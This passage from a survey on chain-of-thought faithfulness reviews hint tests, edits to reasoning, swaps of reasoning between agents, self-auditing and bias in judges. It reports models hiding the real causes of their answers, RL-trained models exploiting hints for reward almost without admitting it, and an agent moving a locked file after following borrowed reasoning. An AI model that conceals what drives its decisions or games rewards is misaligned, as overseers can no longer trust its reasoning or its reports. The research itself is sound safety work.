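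Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer by introducing a cause themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces tests of whether models acknowledge hints to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models followed misleading patterns in a prompt without mentioning them. In one version, a supposed expert suggested an answer, and in another, the correct option in the examples was always in the same position. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic then tested two reasoning models with six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the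 hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

In the same study, models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit the hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. Training an agent on final rewards alone does not particularly encourage it to describe what it is really doing.

Young extended the test to 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. One hint said a Stanford professor believed the answer was, for example, C. Another said the model had chosen C in an earlier conversation, and a third said someone had obtained C from the answer key without authorisation. The hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases.

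Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The lowest rate was 39.7%, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, and the highest was 89.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. Newer models acknowledged the hint more often than older ones in the two families where Young could compare them. The rate rose from 74.8% to 89.9% for DeepSeek and from 56.3% to 68.3% for Qwen.

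How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% of the time and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Young suggests that social pressure is harder for models to acknowledge than an obvious rule violation.

Chance may partly explain why the 35.5% figure is so low. A model that is unsure of an answer can change it between runs for no particular reason, and sometimes the new answer will be the hinted one. In a sixth condition, Young moved the target answer to the first position without adding any text, and models switched to it 186 times. If most of those switches happened by chance, similar ones could make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases in which the earlier-answer hint seemed to work. A model that switched by chance would have had nothing to acknowledge.

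The results also depend heavily on the judging method. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and asked it whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which first searched for telltale phrases, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the main judge gave 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%. Reasoning can easily mention a professor without indicating that the professor's view determined the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its 2025 score, but Young's hints were more explicit and the judges differed, so this is not evidence that the model improved.

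A user who cannot see the full reasoning learns much less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young describes this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one answer, which didn't require discussing the question's background. Either way, the final answer is a poor guide to what influenced the model. This matters for users of current commercial agents, which often show at most a summary of their reasoning.

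Hint tests measure whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out one particular influence on its answers to multiple-choice questions, but they do not show how often an agent's reasoning leaves out something important in ordinary work.

### Changing the reasoning to see what happens

Another approach is to edit the reasoning itself. If a model gives the same answer whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably did not produce the answer. Lanham and colleagues tried four kinds of edit on a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic:

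| Edit | Question it addresses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Had the model already settled on an answer? | Varied widely between tasks |
| Insert a mistake, then let the model continue | Does the model use what it has written? | Varied in much the same way |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | Does the extra text help only by giving the model more computation? | No improvement from the dots |
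| Reword the reasoning | Does the exact wording carry hidden information? | Accuracy hardly changed |

In one example from Lanham and colleagues, the model clearly used the text of its reasoning. An algebra question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from the false number and got 6%. That was not one of the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

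On algebra questions, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of elementary science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, because the model could already answer most of them without reasoning. Larger models also tended to depend less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often after reasoning than a 13-billion-parameter model did. This fits the results from the household game, where written thoughts made almost no difference to some newer models, though the placebo thoughts gave mixed results.

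Lanham and colleagues point out that an unchanged answer doesn't prove the reasoning was unfaithful. A person who knows at once that 7 × 8 is 56 can still explain correctly why. The researchers also had no independent way to see what the model was doing internally, so their tests can rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness but cannot certify that a chain of reasoning is faithful.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from a similar test. Khanzadeh reversed the logic of the first reasoning step in a GPT-4o agent and let the agent continue. Its final answer stayed essentially the same on 96% of science questions and 92% of general-knowledge questions, but on only 20% of mathematical questions. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change, but still gave its original answer.

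Khanzadeh calls this "reasoning theater", but also notes that the agent often spotted the contradiction in a later step and returned to the correct answer. Users would want an agent to correct false statements in its own notes, and if it writes the correction down, its final reasoning may be perfectly faithful. The evidence is also thin, because the paper describes a set of 500 questions but bases its discussion on 30 audited traces.

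### Borrowed reasoning

Experiments that swap whole passages of reasoning give clearer results for agents. In *Computation, Not Memory*, a small model, Qwen3-8B, has to move files but leave locked ones alone. The experiment uses pairs of histories that differ only in whether one log file is locked. With its own reasoning, the agent moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when it was unlocked, and was never seen to move it when it was locked.

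The agent then received the locked history along with reasoning written for the unlocked one. It moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as often as it had moved the unlocked file. The newer Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs, exactly as often as the unlocked one. In a harder version where the lock changed partway through, changing the history while keeping the reasoning the same affected the action in at most two pairs. The action depended almost entirely on the lock status given in the reasoning, even though the history contained the correct status.

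*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a game. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b had to cross a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text, picking up a key and opening a door on the way to the goal. When the researchers gave it the map from one situation and its reasoning from another, it put a probability of 60% to 67% on the move that reasoning had led to, and 13% to 17% on the move it had originally chosen for the map.

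Okcu and colleagues added a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time if it had been less than 70% sure of its first choice, and 62.5% of the time even if it had been at least 95% sure. Neutral sentences changed its choice in fewer than 10% of cases.

These results are good evidence that an agent's thoughts affect its actions. But the more an agent relies on its written reasoning, the more damage one false sentence can do. In the file experiment, the agent would have done better to check the history again.

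The reasoning can still make it look as if the agent chose later than it did. Okcu and colleagues stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it pick a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In all but one of 753 decisions where the reasoning also contained an explicit commitment to a move, the preference had settled before that commitment, usually by several hundred tokens. The first half of the reasoning may still have produced the choice, so this does not make the whole record unfaithful.

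The model's view of the map did not fully explain its choices either. In three examples, it correctly answered a separate question about whether a wall blocked its path but still walked into the wall, though three examples are too few to show how often this happens. Its preferred move changed 682 times during the reasoning that the team examined, and only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether any of its answers about its current situation were correct. An agent can have the relevant information and still fail to use it, much as Haiku did with its own poker rule.

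### Self-auditing before acting

If an agent's reasoning influences its actions, correcting the reasoning before it acts might prevent some mistakes. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SAVER. The model drafts several lines of reasoning under different instructions, such as to begin with the evidence or with its assumptions. It picks two that differ in structure and checks each step for problems such as contradictions, circular reasoning and missing evidence. It then repairs only the faulty steps and checks them again, for up to ten rounds.

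One question was about the seating capacity of an arena. A draft gave 3,700, a guess based on similar arenas, which hold between 3,500 and 4,000 people. The audit flagged the guess as unjustified, and the repair replaced it with a figure from a source.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA:

| Method | Reasoning with no violations found | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.9% | 38.3% |
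| Debate between several agents | 36.7% | 43.1% |
| SAVER without repair | 33.7% | 44.0% |
| SAVER | 81.4% | 43.7% |

SAVER more than tripled the share of reasoning without violations compared with chain of thought, but its repairs did not make the answers more accurate. It scored 43.7% with the repairs and 44.0% without them. Its small lead over debate could be due to chance.

Yuan and colleagues call a step faithful if the available evidence supports it. This standard is useful for an agent that will act on its reasoning, but it does not test what produced the answer. A model might guess 3,700, find a source that happens to agree and rewrite its reasoning around that source. The new version would pass the audit but describe where the answer came from less accurately than the original.

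The same auditing procedure both repaired the reasoning and scored the results, which gave SAVER an advantage over methods that did not use it. An independent check by people would show how much of the improvement is real. All the tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The repeated audits also require extra computation.

### Reasons for scores in a search tree

A tree search keeps a better record of its choices than a single loop does, because the outer program stores every branch it tried, each branch's score and the rule it used to choose between them. In LATS, the program follows the branch with the highest sum of value and exploration bonus. That sum determines the choice, and anyone can recalculate it. Because the program follows a formula, the branch it reports choosing is the branch it takes, and it cannot override its own rule as Haiku did.

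But a language model produces the scores, and the reasons it gives for them can be as unfaithful as any other reasoning. None of the tree search studies described so far tests this, so the rest of the argument is by analogy.

The closest evidence comes from models that judge finished answers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts and give a reason. They added a label to each text, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and swapped the labels. On factual explanations, swapping the dates moved GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first text by 30 percentage points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates. On creative writing, the shift for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points, again with no mention. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons for the factual texts, but its choices still shifted by 32 points.

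A state evaluator in a search tree could have similar biases. It might give higher scores to longer thoughts, or to the first branch in a list, and then cite the plan's quality as the reason. The program would record the biased score accurately and follow it. However, the instructions to Marioriyad and colleagues' judges listed the choice before the reason, while the evaluators in Tree of Thoughts and LATS usually reason before they give a score, so their reasons could affect it. The judges were also fairly old models.

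A researcher could test this directly with what *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls cue invariance. The test keeps the evidence the same, changes something irrelevant and checks whether the judge's decision or explanation changes. In tree search, the researcher could rescore the same partial solution with the branches reordered or the thoughts reworded. If the score changed and the explanation did not mention the new order or wording, it would have left out part of the cause.

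An evaluator's scores do not always seem to follow from its comments. In the machine-learning tasks of Chittepu and colleagues, the evaluator's comments were often sensible, but its scores barely reflected progress. Averaging makes scores even harder to explain. In Koh and colleagues' web agent, each page's score was the average of 20 separate judgements, so no single explanation accounts for it.

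The record also becomes less informative when the model takes over choosing branches. A TreeFlex log shows where the model resumed its work and what instruction it wrote, but the explanation for that choice again comes from the model itself. TreeSeeker is easier to check because the model rates each option's value, uncertainty and risk. Someone could apply Wang's poker test by counting how often the model chooses the option with the highest total from its own ratings.

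Splitting a problem into parts may make a model's stated reasoning more faithful. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that corrupting the reasoning changed models' answers much more often when it consisted of subquestions and their answers than when it was an ordinary chain of thought. The answers seemed to depend more on the written reasoning. Trees that divide a question into sub-goals might benefit in the same way. Lanham and colleagues expected their own tests to work on Tree of Thoughts too, but they did not try this.

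Tree search, unlike a single line of work, lets the program go back to a branch the evaluator rejected as impossible and search it anyway. In the crosswords, this would have shown that "agend" was a valid word. This check would show whether the evaluator's verdict was right, but not whether its stated reason was the real one.
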